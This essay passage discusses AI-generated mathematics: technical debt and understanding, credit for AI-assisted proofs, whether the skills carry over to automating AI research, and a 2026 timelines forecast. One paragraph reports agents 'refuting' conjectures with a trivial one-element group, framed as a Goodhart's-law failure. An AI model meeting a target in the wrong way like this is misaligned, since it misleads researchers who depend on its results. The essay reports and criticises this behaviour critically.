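Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that the extra work matters more than the answers. "Technical debt" is a programming term for the future work that a quick fix creates. In Cohn's view, mathematicians work mainly to understand things, and an answer without understanding is less useful than it seems. People who don't understand a subject often ask the wrong question, so even a correct answer may not help them.

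His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous statement about addition and prime factors. Even if the proof is valid, other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, so it has had little of the influence such a proof should have.

Cohn also describes open problems as part of an exchange. Someone who publishes a problem directs others to fruitful work. Whoever solves it helps everyone understand the solution and, if possible, poses new problems. When Maryna Viazovska solved a problem that Cohn had worked on for years, her solution gave him new directions to pursue. An agent that delivers only a cryptic proof takes away an open problem and leaves others to explain the solution and look for new problems. They get little reward for this, because mathematicians give less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one. Cohn expects this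 to change, perhaps quickly.

Liu would reverse the usual order of credit for AI-assisted proofs, ranking the people who explain a proof above those who obtained it, and the people who built the tools far below both. This is a personal opinion, but not a self-serving one, because Liu builds such tools himself.

Credit also affects what people are willing to share. Liu describes mathematicians who keep their ideas secret because a competitor could give them to an AI and finish first. If many did so, agents would have fewer recent conjectures to work on, since nearly all those they have settled came from published papers and lists.

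Others give more weight to the answers. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues against preserving unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. He wants public knowledge and understanding to grow, whether people or machines make the discoveries. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further and welcomes useful truths that nobody yet understands.

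Nguyen has a point, because mathematicians already cite theorems whose proofs they have never read, and a Lean check makes that safer. Cohn's argument is more convincing for a field than for a single theorem. A geometer can use one unexplained result as a step, but a subject made up mostly of unexplained results would give people little idea of what to ask next. Goldberg (2026) raises a similar concern in *Mathematics and AI*, where she sees a threat to the human institutions that exist to understand mathematics, but not to mathematics itself.

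In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that the aims of AI companies and of mathematicians had diverged. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) objects that asking what will happen to mathematics treats mathematicians as spectators, and would rather they decide what they want to happen.

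### From mathematics to AI research

Success in mathematics might also mean that agents can automate AI research, including building better agents. One reason to think so is that they can work alone for a long time. Danus spent about five days on matroid tangent classes, and Pharos spent nearly 20 hours on the Miyaoka–Mori criterion. Agents can also be inexpensive to run. In the random sample of recent conjectures, each answer cost a little over $3.

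AI research also requires many of the same skills, such as reading papers, writing and running programs, dividing up work and looking for mistakes. Pixton's search for missing relations ran in Codex, an ordinary coding agent. Liu expects techniques that work in mathematics to carry over to other long tasks, such as software engineering research and tuning programs for AI chips.

Some AI research has already been automated on a small scale. Kambhamettu and colleagues' study of conjecture generation was AI research, and they used Claude Code to implement its experiments and analyses.

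The main objection is that mathematics gives unusually clear feedback. Researchers can check the Jacobian counterexample with a single calculation, without building or training anything first. Liu recommends mathematics as a testing ground because correctness is objective in principle and there is no noise from the physical world.

In the conjecture study, it was still unclear after 30 papers whether the graph helped. If judges prefer conjectures made with the graph 63% of the time, and each paper yields one clear verdict, an experiment would need about 115 papers to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At no more than $14 for each pair of conjectures, generating them would cost at most about $1,600. But if an AI researcher had to train models for each comparison, at a cost of, say, $100,000, the experiment would cost $11.5 million. An agent that fails nine times in ten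 is useful when a failure costs a few dollars and a checker can discard it, but much less useful when every failure costs as much as a training run.

Someone who expects the skills to transfer can reply that much of AI research isn't like this. To test a faster program for a chip, an agent can confirm that the outputs are unchanged and measure the time, which is almost as decisive as checking a proof. It can also try an idea on small models before training a large one. Feedback in mathematics isn't always clear either. Liu points out that it is hard to tell whether a partial result is meaningful, and that one wrong lemma can waste all the work built on it. Agents have still found long proofs, some without using Lean during the search.

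The sceptic's best reply is that a numerical target is easy to measure but also easy to meet in the wrong way. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) quotes Tao's warning that AI in mathematics is especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people make it a target. Agents did something similar when they "refuted" conjectures with a one-element group, but whoever posed the conjecture can spot that problem in a minute. A training method that raises a test score for the wrong reason can mislead researchers until they use it on a large model. Results from small experiments may also not hold at a larger scale.

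Liu thinks it is unclear, even within mathematics, whether a person or a model that is good in one area will be good in another. The mathematical results are therefore good evidence that agents can carry out long projects with a clear goal. They are much weaker evidence about whether agents can choose worthwhile experiments or interpret noisy data, because people set most of the goals and the answers were not noisy.

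### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Evidence from AI research itself avoids this problem, and some forecasters rely on it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

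Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Earlier versions of the forecast relied on other data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) discussed when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. The group's original model predicted that date using measurements of the length of programming tasks AI can complete, made by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added evidence on revenue and on how much AI speeds up work.

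Very little of the evidence for this forecast comes from mathematics. Coding tests, a laboratory's productivity and company revenue would all be the same if no agent had ever proved a theorem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came ten days after the November update, so it could not have influenced that change. The forecast therefore depends little on the new theorems or on whether mathematical skill transfers to other fields.

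The forecast depends heavily on an estimate for one laboratory, and speeding up researchers is different from replacing them. A laboratory that works twice as fast may have fully automated half of its work and none of the rest. If the rest consists of choosing experiments and judging their results, further progress on the automated half will not make the laboratory any faster.

The forecasters can answer that the share of research models cannot do keeps shrinking. In mathematics, several judgements about what models could not do were proved wrong within a few months, and the same could happen in AI research. One way to test this would be to have agents and researchers each propose a set of AI experiments, run them all on the same budget, and compare the results without knowing who proposed which.
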